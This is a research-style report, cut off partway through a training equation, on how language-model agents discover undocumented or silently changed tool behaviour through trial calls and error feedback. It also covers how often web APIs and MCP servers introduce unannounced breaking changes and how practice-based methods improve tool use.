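# How language models learn unfamiliar or silently changed tools through exploration and error feedback

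## What a model knows about a tool and what a trial call adds

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To check a train time or send an email, it needs a tool, which is a function outside the model that it calls with arguments and that returns a result. A tool can be a web API (a service that other programs call over the internet) or a shell command, for example. An agent is a language model that works through a task by calling a tool, reading the result and choosing its next step.

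Agents mostly learn how to use a tool from its documentation, but documentation has gaps, and developers don't always update it when they change their services. An agent can make a probe call, which tests how the tool behaves rather than trying to finish the user's task, and infer the tool's current rules from the response. How much it learns depends on what it already believes about the tool and how much the response reveals.

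### One call from start to finish

Take an invented hotel tool, `book_room`. The model receives this definition:

```json
{
  "name": "book_room",
  "description": "Books a room for one night.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "date":   { "type": "string",
                  "description": "Date of the stay, e.g. 05/05/2027" },
      "guests": { "type": "integer" }
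    },
    "required": ["date", "guests"]
  }
}
```

Tool documentation consists of natural-language descriptions and a schema, the machine-readable part that gives the tool's name, its parameters and their types. The layout here follows *Tools* (2026), the July 2026 specification in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through this standard. The agent's software requests the tool definitions from the server with a `tools/list` message and places them in the model's context, the text that the model works from.

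Now a user wants a room for two on 3 April 2027. The model writes a structured call to `book_room` with the arguments `{"date": "03/04/2027", "guests": 2}`. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model only emits this request. The application's code (or, for some tools, Anthropic's servers) runs the operation and passes the result back to the model. For a developer-defined tool, the model receives the schema and the result but never the implementation. Here the result might be `{"accepted": true}`. The model reads it and either makes another call or tells the user that the room is booked.

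*OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) represents a tool by its name *n*, documentation *d*, parameters *p* and executable function *e*. When the model composes a call, its output depends on the user's query and on *n*, *d* and *p* for each available tool, but not on *e*. The system then computes *r* = *e*(arguments) and appends *r* to the context, so the model's next output also depends on *r*. A trial call therefore shows the model what *e* returns for one set of arguments.

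A trial call doesn't always add even that much. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, a survey by Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), represents the result of executing a tool in state *s* as a pair (*f*, *s′*), where *f* is the feedback and *s′* is the new state of the environment. The agent reads *f*, but the booking is in *s′*. If the hotel's system reads dates month first, *s′* now contains a room booked for 4 March instead of 3 April, and the feedback `{"accepted": true}` doesn't show the error. The unwanted booking is also a side effect, a lasting change the call has made in the world.

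### Training, documentation and behaviour

The many booking services and date formats in the model's training data shape even its first call to `book_room`. Sometimes a developer deliberately trains a model to use specific tools. For example, Anthropic publishes fixed schemas for common operations such as running shell commands and editing files, and has trained its models on thousands of successful runs with those exact schemas. According to its documentation, the models call these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same job.

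In *ScrambleToolBench*, Toh, Majumder and colleagues (2026) measured how much models rely on familiar tool names. In August 2026 they gave 15 models a simulated terminal with 28 tools, first under ordinary names such as `list_dir` and then under random ones. On average, the models completed 93% of five-task episodes with ordinary names and 32% with scrambled ones. GPT-5.4 fell from 100% to 10%, while Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash stayed at 100%. The scrambled version also withheld the parameter definitions and disguised the markers of success and failure, so the different names may not explain the whole gap.

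When a tool's documentation leaves something unspecified, models rely on what they learned in training. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin et al., 2026) tested six models (Inkling, MiniMax-M3, Muse-Glimmer-30B and the Flash versions of DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8) on small calendar, task-list and mail services. In one condition, the documentation gave the range of a number but not its meaning. Models with no earlier experience of the service succeeded in every run where January was month 1, and in 40% of runs where January was month 0. They tended to treat January as month 1 by default, which was correct for only one version of the service.

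Training can also override clear documentation. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, collected 270 changes to Python libraries that postdated the training data of 11 models, and asked the models to write code with the new usage. The models, from the DeepSeek-Coder, CodeLlama, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o-mini families, were already old. Given a short description of the change, they produced code that ran in 42.55% of cases, counting only programs that adopted the change. Adding the full documentation raised this to 66.36%. Among the programs that didn't adopt the change, 16.4% used the old function. Current models may well do better, but the same conflict can arise for them, since every model's training data ends at some date.

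The tool's behaviour can depart from both. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, sent four requests to a commercial people-search service, changing only the job level and the company size:

| Job level | Company size | Records returned |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | omitted | 160,884 |

All four calls came back as successes. General knowledge of English makes `vice_president` a sensible guess, and the schema permits it because it declares the field as free text. But the service accepts only `vp` and returns an empty list for `vice_president`. It also discards any size range containing a hyphen, so the last two counts match.

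A tool's behaviour determines what a call does, even when the documentation says otherwise, but the tool's answer can still be wrong. In *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025) asked models the same questions with and without tools. GPT-4o, long since superseded, gave conflicting answers on 14.1% of the questions. That 14.1% consists of 7.2% where the tool-based answer was right, 2.7% where the answer from memory was right, and 4.2% where neither was.

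### Two kinds of opacity

The missing date order in `book_room` is easy to fix by adding "day first" to the description. Hallinan and colleagues use the term "documentation opacity" for cases like this, where a tool behaves deterministically and a person could describe it, but the description is missing or wrong. They attribute this to legacy systems whose rules nobody wrote down and to open marketplaces of MCP servers whose descriptions vary in quality.

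They call behaviour that is too complex to describe fully "intrinsic opacity". A search engine may take a single text field and still rank results in ways its developers can't always predict. Suppose the hotel offered a `find_nice_room` tool with a language model behind it. An agent couldn't learn from the schema which requests the tool handles well. Trial calls could show tendencies, such as better results for short requests, but the agent would have to treat these as tendencies, not as fixed rules.

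The two categories are less distinct than their names suggest. Hallinan and colleagues classify their chess environment as intrinsically opaque, but in one version the agent chooses among move-suggesting tools that differ only in playing strength, which a developer could state in a few words. The task is still hard because one suggested move reveals little about an engine's strength. So it seems worth asking separately whether anyone could describe a tool's behavior and whether a few calls are enough to learn it.

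### What can come back

In *Learning Evolving Tools for Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) divide execution feedback into error messages, the output of successful calls, and whether the whole task succeeded.

An error message is the most direct of these, because it can name the rule that the call broke. In ScrambleToolBench, a call with the wrong parameters returns the expected ones with their types, so a single failure supplies most of a missing schema. Chen and colleagues separate invocation errors, caused by a wrong name or argument, from deprecation errors, which report that the developers have removed a function and recommend its replacement. Other messages contain almost no information. *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors* (fredericbarthelet, 2025), a proposal for the Model Context Protocol, describes a flight-booking tool that rejects past dates.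 The schema language can express the date format but not the rule that the date must be in the future. If the server returns "Invalid params" as a protocol error, the client software intercepts it and the model never receives the reason. According to the proposal, the code editor Cursor typically sent the same past date three times when this happened. If the server instead returns a tool result with the reason and today's date, the model can correct the date on its next call. The protocol's maintainers accepted the proposal, and under the July 2026 specification, clients should pass such errors to the model.

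A model may learn nothing about a tool even from a clear error. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* includes one sample error for a missing `location` parameter and another for a weather service that is down. The missing parameter is a lasting requirement for calling the tool, but the outage may be over a minute later. An error also concerns only the call that failed, so it doesn't show what the tool does with the calls it accepts.

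To tell whether a tool handled a call as intended, the agent needs output that shows what the tool did. If `book_room` returned `{"booked_for": "2027-03-04"}`, the model could see that the tool had swapped day and month, but it couldn't tell from `{"accepted": true}`. Often one output isn't enough, and the agent has to compare it with another. In the people-search example, 160,884 records looks like a normal result until the same query without the size filter returns the same number, which suggests that the tool ignored the filter.

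Whether a faulty call produces an error depends largely on how the developer wrote the rule it breaks. Li and colleagues sent deliberately altered calls to live services from 27 vendors. When the schema stated the rule in a form a program can check, such as a list of allowed values, the caller got an error in all 111 cases, including rejections by the gateway in front of the vendors. When the rule appeared only in a sentence of the description, 44 of 61 calls failed without an error.

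Task outcome catches mistakes that neither errors nor outputs expose, because it measures what the user cares about. Chen and colleagues score it as 1 for success and −1 for failure. That score covers the whole chain of calls, so it doesn't identify the faulty one. Assigning it also requires knowing the right answer. In a benchmark, a program can assign the score immediately, but in the hotel's case the outcome isn't known until two guests arrive on 3 April and find no room.

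### Where a lesson can stay

Suppose the agent has worked out that `book_room` reads dates month first. The lesson stays in the context as text for as long as the conversation lasts. The agent can also save it to a file outside the model, as a note, a corrected description or an entry in a skill library (a store of reusable procedures that an agent has written down from earlier tasks). The saved text helps in a later session only if something loads it back into the context.

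The lesson can instead go into the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model writes. Fine-tuning continues training on chosen examples, here records of correct tool calls, to make the model more likely to produce similar ones. Reinforcement learning lets the model make its own attempts, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

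Text is a good place to keep a fact like the date order, because anyone can correct a line in a file when the tool changes, while correcting the weights takes more training. In their survey of tool use, Xu and colleagues likewise credit methods that leave the weights alone with low overhead and easy adaptation to new tools. But a model can have the new usage in its context and still write the old one from memory, as the Python study shows.

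Chen and colleagues use both the prompt and the weights, for different purposes. During a task, their model can rewrite the tool descriptions in its own prompt once a new form of call has worked. They then fine-tune the model on its successful attempts, hoping it will learn to read errors and update descriptions rather than memorize the details of any one tool. To check which it has learned, they test it on another set of altered tools that appears in neither the training data nor the prompts.

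### Unfamiliar tools and changed tools

An agent may need trial calls in three situations. The simplest is when a tool is unfamiliar, meaning the agent has never used it and the documentation doesn't tell it enough. The agent's expectations then come from training and any documentation there is, and it may at least have reason to be careful.

The other two begin with a breaking change, which makes calls that used to work fail or mean something else. Suppose an agent has used `book_room` for months with dates written day first, and the developers switch the tool to month first. A request for 25 April, `25/04/2027`, now has 25 as the month, so the tool rejects it. This is an explicit failure, one that returns an error message, so the agent at least knows that something is wrong. A request for 3 April, `03/04/2027`, goes through but books 4 March. A change is silent when calls still succeed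 and return plausible output, and nobody has updated the documentation.

In this example, the same change can put the agent in either situation, depending on the date. Of the 365 dates in 2027, the tool would reject 221, book the wrong day for 132, and treat 12 (1 January, 2 February and so on) as before. An agent that booked only dates from the 1st to the 12th of each month would never get an error. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) found that six models from the Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 families treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 58.8%.

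### Announced and unannounced changes

An announced change appears in the documentation the model receives. After an unannounced change, the tool behaves differently but the model still has the old documentation. Under the Model Context Protocol, a server whose list of tools changes should notify subscribed clients, which can then fetch the new definitions. Those definitions would show a renamed parameter, but not the switch in date order, which leaves the definition of `book_room` unchanged.

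Many studies of "changing tools" test only announced changes, which the model can see in the tool descriptions or tool list. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) altered 123 MCP servers and compared agents on the old and new versions. Task fulfilment fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, even though each agent started with the altered servers' descriptions. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) renamed parameters, reworded descriptions and added distracting tools, all visible to the model, but did not change what the tools did. On one set of 200 examples, Qwen3.5-9B got 45 calls wrong that it had got right before the changes. These losses come from misreading or mishandling an interface that the model can see, so they are weak evidence about whether a model can discover a change that nobody has told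 it about.

Chen and colleagues set up that harder case by running altered tools on the server while the prompts contain only the old usage. The model can learn the new names, parameters and response formats only from feedback.

Xu and colleagues call all the changes in their calendar experiments silent because the service accepts outdated calls without returning an error. One change renames the field `attendees` to `guests`, and the definition in the model's context can list the new name, which makes the change announced in the sense used here. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, having just scheduled an event under the old version, still wrote `attendees`, and the service stored an event without participants. An agent could have avoided this mistake by reading the definition. Another change moves the top of a priority scale from 1 to 4 but leaves the definition the same, so an agent had to search the documentation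 or check what the service had stored.

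## How often web APIs and agent tools change without warning

An agent that isn't told about a change to a tool has to discover it by trial. How often that happens depends on how often developers change their services and how often they warn the people and programs that use them. Researchers have studied this for web APIs and MCP servers mainly by comparing successive versions of published descriptions, and they know much less about changes that don't alter the description.

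### What counts as a breaking change

A client is any program that calls an API, such as a phone app or an agent. Many developers describe their web APIs in OpenAPI, a machine-readable format that lists the paths clients can call, the data each request must contain and the form of each response. Suppose the hotel behind `book_room` publishes such an API. Its developers could break existing clients by changing it. If they removed the path `/bookings`, those clients would call an address that no longer exists. If they returned a price as the text `"120 EUR"` instead of the number `120`, the clients would try to do arithmetic on text. If they began requiring an email address with every booking, the service would reject bookings sent without one.

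Adding a path or an optional parameter is safe, since old calls still work. Other changes are harder to classify. If a service stops requiring a security token, old clients will keep sending one and may break unless the service ignores it. Serbout and Pautasso (2024), in *How Many Web APIs Evolve Following Semantic Versioning?*, sorted 195 kinds of change into 96 breaking, 66 non-breaking and 33 "undecidable" ones like this.

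These categories fit conventional programs better than agents. A language model can probably read "120 EUR" as easily as 120. But Serbout and Pautasso count the removal of an optional response field as non-breaking, and an agent that used that field to check its booking could no longer check it that way.

### Version numbers

Developers can warn clients about incompatible changes through the version number. Under semantic versioning, a release is numbered major.minor.patch. Going from 2.3.1 to 3.0.0 means incompatible changes, going to 2.4.0 means new features, and going to 2.3.2 means a bug fix. Old calls should still work after a minor or patch release, so if developers always followed this scheme, a client could accept those releases without checking anything.

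Serbout and Pautasso collected OpenAPI files that developers had committed to GitHub between 2015 and January 2024. They kept 3,075 APIs that had at least ten valid commits, used semantic version numbers throughout and had changed version at least once. They found 506,273 changes between consecutive versions. If the undecidable changes are harmless, 927 of the APIs never broke their clients, and another 517 broke them only in releases with a new major version number. The remaining 1,631 APIs, or 53%, broke clients at least once in a release without a new major version number.

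The paper's abstract gives 1,970 for this last group, but that figure mixes two ways of counting. It is 2,487 minus 517, where 2,487 is the number of APIs with breaking changes if every undecidable change counts as breaking, and 517 comes from treating undecidable changes as non-breaking. If they count as breaking throughout, 588 APIs never broke clients, 180 always marked the break, and 2,307 broke clients at least once without marking it. The share of APIs that failed to warn clients through the version number is therefore 53% if undecidable changes count as non-breaking and 75% if they count as breaking.

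The hotel's three hypothetical changes are all common in the data. This is how many releases of each type contained them:

| Breaking change | APIs affected | Major releases | Minor releases | Patch releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path removed without deprecation | 1,211 | 246 | 629 | 557 |
| Type of a response field changed | 714 | 100 | 335 | 406 |
| Required field added to a request | 339 | 62 | 169 | 154 |

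Major releases are rare, which explains part of the pattern. About 19% of major releases removed paths, compared with 10% of minor and 7% of patch releases. Major releases are therefore riskier, but minor and patch releases are not guaranteed to be safe. Some of the apparent violations may be legitimate, because semantic versioning permits any change while the major number is 0, and the rule Serbout and Pautasso applied makes no exception for such versions.

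### Deprecation notices

Developers can also warn clients by deprecating part of an API, which means marking it as something to stop using, usually because they plan to remove it. OpenAPI has a `deprecated` field for this. A useful notice also names the replacement and the removal date.

Clients of web APIs need warning of changes more than users of software libraries do. A developer can keep using an old copy of a library, but a web API provider can switch off an old version at any time, as Espinha, Zaidman and Gross (2014) point out in *Web API Fragility*. They had found that some providers forced clients to migrate within as little as four months.

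Few developers mark an API operation as deprecated before removing it. An operation is one action on one path, such as creating a booking. Di Lauro, Serbout and Pautasso (2022), in *To deprecate or to simply drop operations?*, studied the GitHub histories of 41,627 APIs. Developers removed operations without deprecating them first in 24.6% of the APIs, and deprecated an operation before removing it in only 0.6%. Deprecation notices were also a poor sign of coming removal, because developers went on to remove only 5.2% of the operations they had explicitly marked as deprecated.

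Many of these removals probably affected no users. The files came from public GitHub repositories, and Di Lauro and colleagues didn't separate APIs still in development from those already in use. Half of the removals came within 9.5 days of the operation being added to the file, which looks more like drafting than the withdrawal of a public service. Developers later restored 10.9% of what they had removed. Serbout and Pautasso's data also come from GitHub and may not represent the private APIs of large companies.

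Published APIs, not only drafts, seem to change without warning. *A First Look at the Deprecation of RESTful APIs* (Yasmin, Tian and Yang, 2020) examined APIs from a public directory that includes services such as Gmail and Slack, leaving out versions labelled as alpha, beta or preview. It found 251 versions that introduced breaking changes, and in 219 of these cases (87.3%) the previous version contained no deprecation notice. This figure may understate the problem, because a notice about any part of the API counted as a warning, even if the developers then broke a different part. But the sample is old and narrow. It dates from October 2019, and 102 of the 133 APIs with breaking changes belonged to Microsoft's Azure cloud platform.

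In the same study, Yasmin and colleagues looked at how the providers of 219 APIs with deprecated parts told clients about the deprecations. All of them used documentation, and some added release notes or blog posts. Only three put a warning in the response to a call. Jira and Kubernetes used a header (extra information sent with the response), and NBA Stats used an error message. An agent working from a saved definition sees the responses but not the documentation or release notes, so for the other 216 APIs it would have had no warning until the old call failed.

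### Changes to MCP servers

MCP servers can also change without warning, and they are newer and less settled than web APIs. An operator can install some of them as packages and keep an old version for as long as it works. Others are hosted by someone else, and the agent gets whatever version the host is currently running.

Before building MCPEvol-Bench, Liu and colleagues studied both kinds. For packages, they downloaded the version histories of 1,461 servers from npm, a registry of JavaScript software, and kept the 515 servers they could run, which had 9,273 versions in total. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the tools that each server started with and deprecated another 22.1%. The protocol dates from November 2024, so these changes took less than two years. Liu and colleagues don't give a monthly or yearly rate.

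Of the six most common kinds of change, only replacing a tool is likely to make an old call fail. The others included rewritten descriptions, new tools and new optional parameters, none of which should invalidate an old call, although *SchemaCaps* (2026) found that some compatible updates widen what a tool may do. These changes also appear in the tool's definition, so the percentages are a better measure of how quickly a saved definition goes out of date than of how often an agent must discover a change by trial.

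Liu and colleagues tested the addresses of 1,869 remote servers listed on Smithery, a hosting platform, every week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth. They attribute the decline mainly to compatibility conflicts caused by updates, but abandoned or badly configured servers could produce the same errors. More than a quarter of the servers were also already failing when the tests began. An agent that calls a dead server will normally get an error or no answer, so it can tell that the call failed.

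Two studies of the official MCP registry, a public catalogue of servers, suggest that change is less frequent there. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) tracked the catalogue for 89 days and found that 11.9% of its entries changed within 30 days. Three-quarters of the servers never changed their entry during the study, while the most active 5% made 61% of all changes. How often an agent encounters changes therefore depends heavily on which servers it uses.

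*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the registry's whole history up to August 2026. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network address. This share is much higher than Bharti's result, but it leaves out servers with a single version. The servers that changed make up 21% of all 21,643 servers.

Kraishan defines silent change differently from this report, as any change to a server's description or destination that leaves its identifiers the same. By that definition, 40.6% of the multi-version servers changed silently, but most of them had only rewritten their description. The 370 servers (4.2%) that moved to a different host under the same name are more worrying. Most of these moves were probably routine, as Kraishan says, but clients that had already installed the server received no notice.

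Neither registry study can show whether the tools themselves changed. A registry entry has a short description of the server but no tool definitions, so a developer could rename every parameter of `book_room` without altering the entry.

### What an MCP change notification leaves out

Under the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server notifies a client of changes to its tool list only if the client has subscribed to those notifications. To subscribe, the client sends a `subscriptions/listen` request with `toolsListChanged` set to true, which opens a long-lived connection for the server's notifications. The server must not send types of notification that the client hasn't requested.

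The notification indicates only that the list has changed. According to the documentation for the protocol's Python SDK, the client has to call `tools/list` again to find out what is different. The July revision also requires servers to include a `ttlMs` value with every tool list, as a hint about how many milliseconds the list will stay fresh. A client without a subscription can use this value to decide when to fetch the list again.

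Even when the server sends the notification, the model may not see the new definitions. In a feature request on Cursor's forum (2026), a user reported that the company's command-line program ignored these notifications, so the model kept working from the old tool list until the user restarted the session.

The notification also gives no advance warning. The protocol's maintainers now promise to wait at least twelve months between deprecating and removing one of the protocol's own features, but that promise doesn't cover the tools that servers offer. The hotel's developers could remove `book_room` and send the notification at the same moment.

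The biggest omission is changes in behaviour. Switching the date order doesn't change the definition of `book_room`, so the server has no changed tool list to report.

### Behaviour that changes behind the same interface

Developers often don't regard a change in an API's behaviour as breaking. Lercher, Glock and colleagues (2023), in *Microservice API Evolution in Practice*, interviewed 17 developers, architects and managers at 11 companies. All 17 counted structural changes, such as deleting or renaming a field, as breaking, but only five said the same of changes in behaviour, such as returning a timestamp in a different time zone. Some of the others deliberately changed behaviour to avoid a structural change. All 17 raised the version number for breaking changes, but someone who doesn't consider a new time zone breaking has no reason to raise it.

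Lercher and colleagues note that OpenAPI describes an API's structure and not its behaviour, which makes it easy to leave behaviour undocumented. About half of their interviewees wrote separate documentation for it, for instance to explain how the value of one field affects the meaning of another. A program that compares two OpenAPI files can't detect a change in such a rule, so the GitHub studies, though large, don't count behavioural changes.

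*When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) gives several examples of such changes in agent tools, taken from released MCP servers. In GitHub's server, calling `create_repository` with only a name created a public repository in version 1.3.0 but a private one in version 1.4.0. GitHub's developers also changed the tool's definition, so an agent with the current definition could have known about the change. But operators sometimes return to an older version after a faulty update. If they did so while an agent still had the newer definition, the call would succeed, but the agent could publish code it meant to keep private.

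In another case, the change wasn't visible in the schema. DBHub, a server for working with databases, has a read-only mode that is supposed to prevent changes to the data. Version 0.22.2 carried out a call that changed the database anyway, while version 0.22.6 rejected the same call. The newer behaviour is clearly better, and an agent that relied on the old one would at least get an error. Both examples show that the same call can do different things in different releases, but not how often this happens.

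The nearest thing to a rate comes from software libraries. *Who Broke Me?* (Kong et al., 2026) found that changes in behaviour made up 68.1% of the breaking changes that maintainers of npm packages had marked as such. It also cites a study in which changed default values in the machine-learning library Scikit-learn affected 35% of the client programs examined. If web APIs resembled npm packages, which is a big assumption, comparisons of OpenAPI files would miss most breaking changes. The 68.1% includes only changes that a maintainer noticed and labelled, and because it is a share of breaking changes, it can't show how many a client should expect in a year.

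Researchers have also studied behavioural changes less than structural ones. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), a literature review, found 21 papers on the nature of breaking changes, of which 18 examined structural changes and 9 behavioural ones. One likely reason is that behavioural changes are harder to detect. A program can find a deleted field by comparing two files, but *Client–Library Compatibility Testing with API Interaction Snapshots* (2025) notes that no such comparison detects behavioural changes reliably. Someone has to run both versions or inspect the code. This is laborious for a library and may be impossible for a hosted service, because outsiders usually don't have the code and the old version disappears when the provider replaces it.

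There is no good published measurement of how often live web APIs or MCP tools change their behaviour while their interface stays the same. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) checked MCP tool descriptions against the code behind them, but did not establish how many become outdated after an update. In *MCP-Eco*, Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) assembled 284,845 records of MCP tools, but the collection is a snapshot from June 2026. They plan to keep successive versions in future releases, which would show how definitions change over time. To detect changes in behaviour, researchers would have to send the same calls to live services for months and compare the results. They would also have to distinguish changes in a tool's rules from changes in its data, since a search for hotel rooms on 3 April can return fewer results because more rooms have been booked.

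## Practising on a tool before the real task

An agent can learn how a tool works in an exploration phase, making trial calls before it uses the tool for real tasks. It then makes its early mistakes when no user is waiting for an answer. Some researchers let a model practise on a particular tool and save what it learns. Others train models to test unfamiliar tools routinely.

### Simulated trial and error

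*LLMs in the Imaginarium* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, March 2024) introduced simulated trial and error, in which a model practises on one tool at a time. The model simulates the user by making up requests, but its calls go to the real tool.

With `book_room` and its undocumented month-first dates, one trial might go like this:

1. The model reads the documentation and writes a request that a user might plausibly make, such as "Book a room for two on 25 April 2027." Its prompt asks for a natural and specific request that doesn't mention the tool's name.
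2. It calls `book_room` with the date `25/04/2027`.
3. The tool returns an error, because there is no month 25.
4. The model tries `04/25/2027`, and the tool accepts it. The limit is four calls per trial.
5. The model writes an answer to the imaginary user and then states whether it thinks it fulfilled the request.

The last step is only as reliable as the feedback. If the imaginary user had wanted 3 April, the model would probably have recorded a booking for 4 March as a success.

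The model runs its trials in episodes of four. Its short-term memory keeps the full record of earlier trials in the same episode, including every call and response, in its context. The model can then avoid repeating errors and follow up on details in the tool's output. In a case study of a weather tool, Wang and colleagues found that trials with short-term memory covered 16 attributes, such as humidity, UV index and sunset time. Without this memory, most requests were general questions about the weather. The model also repeatedly requested forecasts by day of the week, which the tool doesn't support, and the share of successful examples fell from 78.3% to 51.7%.

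Complete records would soon fill the context, so each episode starts with an empty short-term memory. The long-term memory keeps only a list of past requests and whether the model thought it had fulfilled each one. The model sees this list before each trial, with an instruction to try something different. All the weather requests were distinct when the model had the list, but only 71.7% covered distinct subjects when it didn't.

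Wang and colleagues had a language model practise on 50 APIs, with 15 episodes for each. Each episode had four trials, and each trial allowed up to four calls. This gives 60 trials and at most 240 calls per API, or at most 12,000 calls for the whole set.

### From trials to examples

Wang and colleagues kept the request, the last call, its result and the final answer from each trial. They removed the examples that GPT-4 classified as invalid. They then set aside 15 examples per API for testing and used ChatGPT to reword the others, producing about 140 per API, or roughly 7,000 in total.

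A model can use these examples in its prompt or in training. For prompting, software finds the eight examples closest in meaning to the user's request and adds them to the context along with the documentation. Fine-tuning uses all the examples, and the fine-tuned model works without any documentation. ChatGPT did all the exploring, so in most cases the examples came from a stronger model than the one using them.

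The table shows the percentage of correct calls. These are 2024 results, and all the models are now very old.

| Model | No practice | Examples in the prompt | Fine-tuned on the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 10.7 | 41.7 | 73.3 |
| Mistral-Instruct-7B | 30.1 | 47.9 | 76.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 60.5 | 75.6 | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 60.8 | 76.3 | not tested |

The paper's main claim is that practice raised Mistral-7B's score from 30.1% to 76.8%, well past the 60.8% that GPT-4 scored without practice. GPT-4 reached 76.3% when it was given the practice examples too. The small models also had more basic things to learn. Only 61.7% of Mistral's calls were valid before fine-tuning, compared with 99.1% afterwards. GPT-4 already wrote valid calls 96.1% of the time, so its gain of 15.5 points is probably a better guide to what practice offers a competent model.

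Wang and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the resulting examples. The model scored 73.3% with the full method, 50.5% without execution feedback, 53.9% without short-term memory, 59.7% without long-term memory and 60.1% without the self-assessment at the end of each trial. Even when the exploring model wrote examples without seeing how the tool responded, fine-tuning on them raised the score from 10.7% to 50.5%, about two-thirds of the improvement from the full method.

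### Weaknesses of the test

The test requests came from the same trials as the training examples, so a model that had practised on requests invented by ChatGPT was tested on more of the same kind. The results don't show how it would handle requests from real users.

Wang and colleagues also scored each call by comparing it with a reference call, not by checking whether it met the user's need. They had little choice, since the right answers to some questions, such as what tomorrow's weather will be, change every day. But when one request asked for the main causes of climate change, the reference call used Wikipedia, and GPT-4 was marked wrong for using Google Search. In a sample of 30 GPT-4 errors, 36.7% were hard to judge for reasons like this. If all of those calls were acceptable, GPT-4's score without practice would be around 75%. A fine-tuned model has an advantage because its training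 examples may show which of two suitable tools the reference calls use.

The choice of tools made practice easier as well. Wang and colleagues picked 10 of the APIs by hand. For the other 40, they started with free, fast APIs, let ChatGPT try them and kept the ones where its calls succeeded most often. This would tend to remove the tools with the worst documentation. Most of the remaining APIs only read data, such as sports results or Wikipedia articles, so a bad practice call to them did no damage.

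Some errors remained even under these conditions. When asked about matches between Leeds United and Sheffield Wednesday, the fine-tuned Mistral entered "Leeds United", but the tool accepts only "Leeds". The documentation lists every valid team name, but it was no longer in the model's context.

### Later practice on particular tools

Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, tested whether a model gets better at tasks written by people by practising on tasks it wrote itself. Llama-3.1-8B tried out a set of tools, then wrote practice tasks, each with a checking program, an example solution and three wrong solutions. Software discarded a task if the checker rejected the example or accepted a wrong solution. The model then attempted the remaining tasks and trained on its successes. Its average score on four sets of existing benchmark tasks rose from 12.0%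 to 23.5%. Its web browsing score rose from 16.2% to 44.9%, but its airline booking score rose only from 2.5% to 4.2%.

A model could also write practice tasks without using the tools, which would take fewer resources. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, October 2026) compared the two approaches on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps such as email and payments. One copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote tasks and another trained on them. Before training, the model solved about 25% of AppWorld's own test tasks. Training on tasks written from a description of the apps raised this to 29.5%. When the task writer first used the apps and based each task on what it had done there, training raised it to 45.8%.

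The comparison is imperfect because when a writer carries out its own task, that run provides the correct end state, whereas for the imagined tasks Liu, Belli and colleagues had to use the most common end state among several attempts. Still, contact with the tools seems to have mattered more here than in Wang and colleagues' study, perhaps because a description can't show what the apps contain or which changes they allow. Adding credit for partly completed tasks brought the score to 59.7%, close to the 62.7% from training on human-written tasks.

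Other recent systems also explore the tools before they write any user tasks. The prompts in *SkillMentor* (2026) tell the agent to sample the available APIs, test the limits of their parameters and feed the output of one call into another. A further prompt turns the call history into realistic user tasks. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) keeps count of what the agent has tried so that it can direct later exploration towards neglected tools.

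Unlike the studies above, *ZhuLong* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, August 2026) was designed to test badly documented tools, in this case chip-design software. Its agent reads the available documentation and looks for gaps, such as whether a parameter accepts an empty list or a negative number. It writes a small test for each gap, runs it in a sandbox (an isolated environment where mistakes do no harm) and adds the answer to the documentation. The evaluation used 158 separate tasks and ran programs to check the results.

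With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, this practice raised the success rate from 75.3% to 78.5%, or five more tasks. The gain was small because the agent could also run code in the sandbox during the task and learn from its errors there. When Liu, Hou and colleagues removed that ability, success fell to 37.3%. Practice also cut the average number of calls per run from 30.9 to 24.1. Of the 34 remaining failures, 12 involved undocumented requirements that the agent had not discovered or had not used. In one, a function for selecting shapes accepted an ordinary Python list without raising an error but didn't register the selection properly, so the next call couldn't delete the shapes.

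### Training the habit of trying tools first

Someone has to repeat this kind of practice for every new tool. In January 2026, Gao, Huang and colleagues introduced a different approach, ToolMaster, in *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction*. They trained models to make a few trial calls whenever they receive a request and a set of tools, before working on the request.

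The training begins with imitation. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, solves requests under instructions to test the tools on sample inputs first. Each record τ therefore has two parts, τ = [τ_trial; τ_exec], where τ_trial contains the trial calls and τ_exec the work on the request. Gao and colleagues kept only records that solved the request and contained a plan, a deliberate test of a tool and a self-correction. The student model then learns to reproduce the teacher's steps by minimizing

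```
L_SFT(θ) = − E [ Σᵢ log π_θ(rᵢ, aᵢ | q, hᵢ₋₁) ]
```

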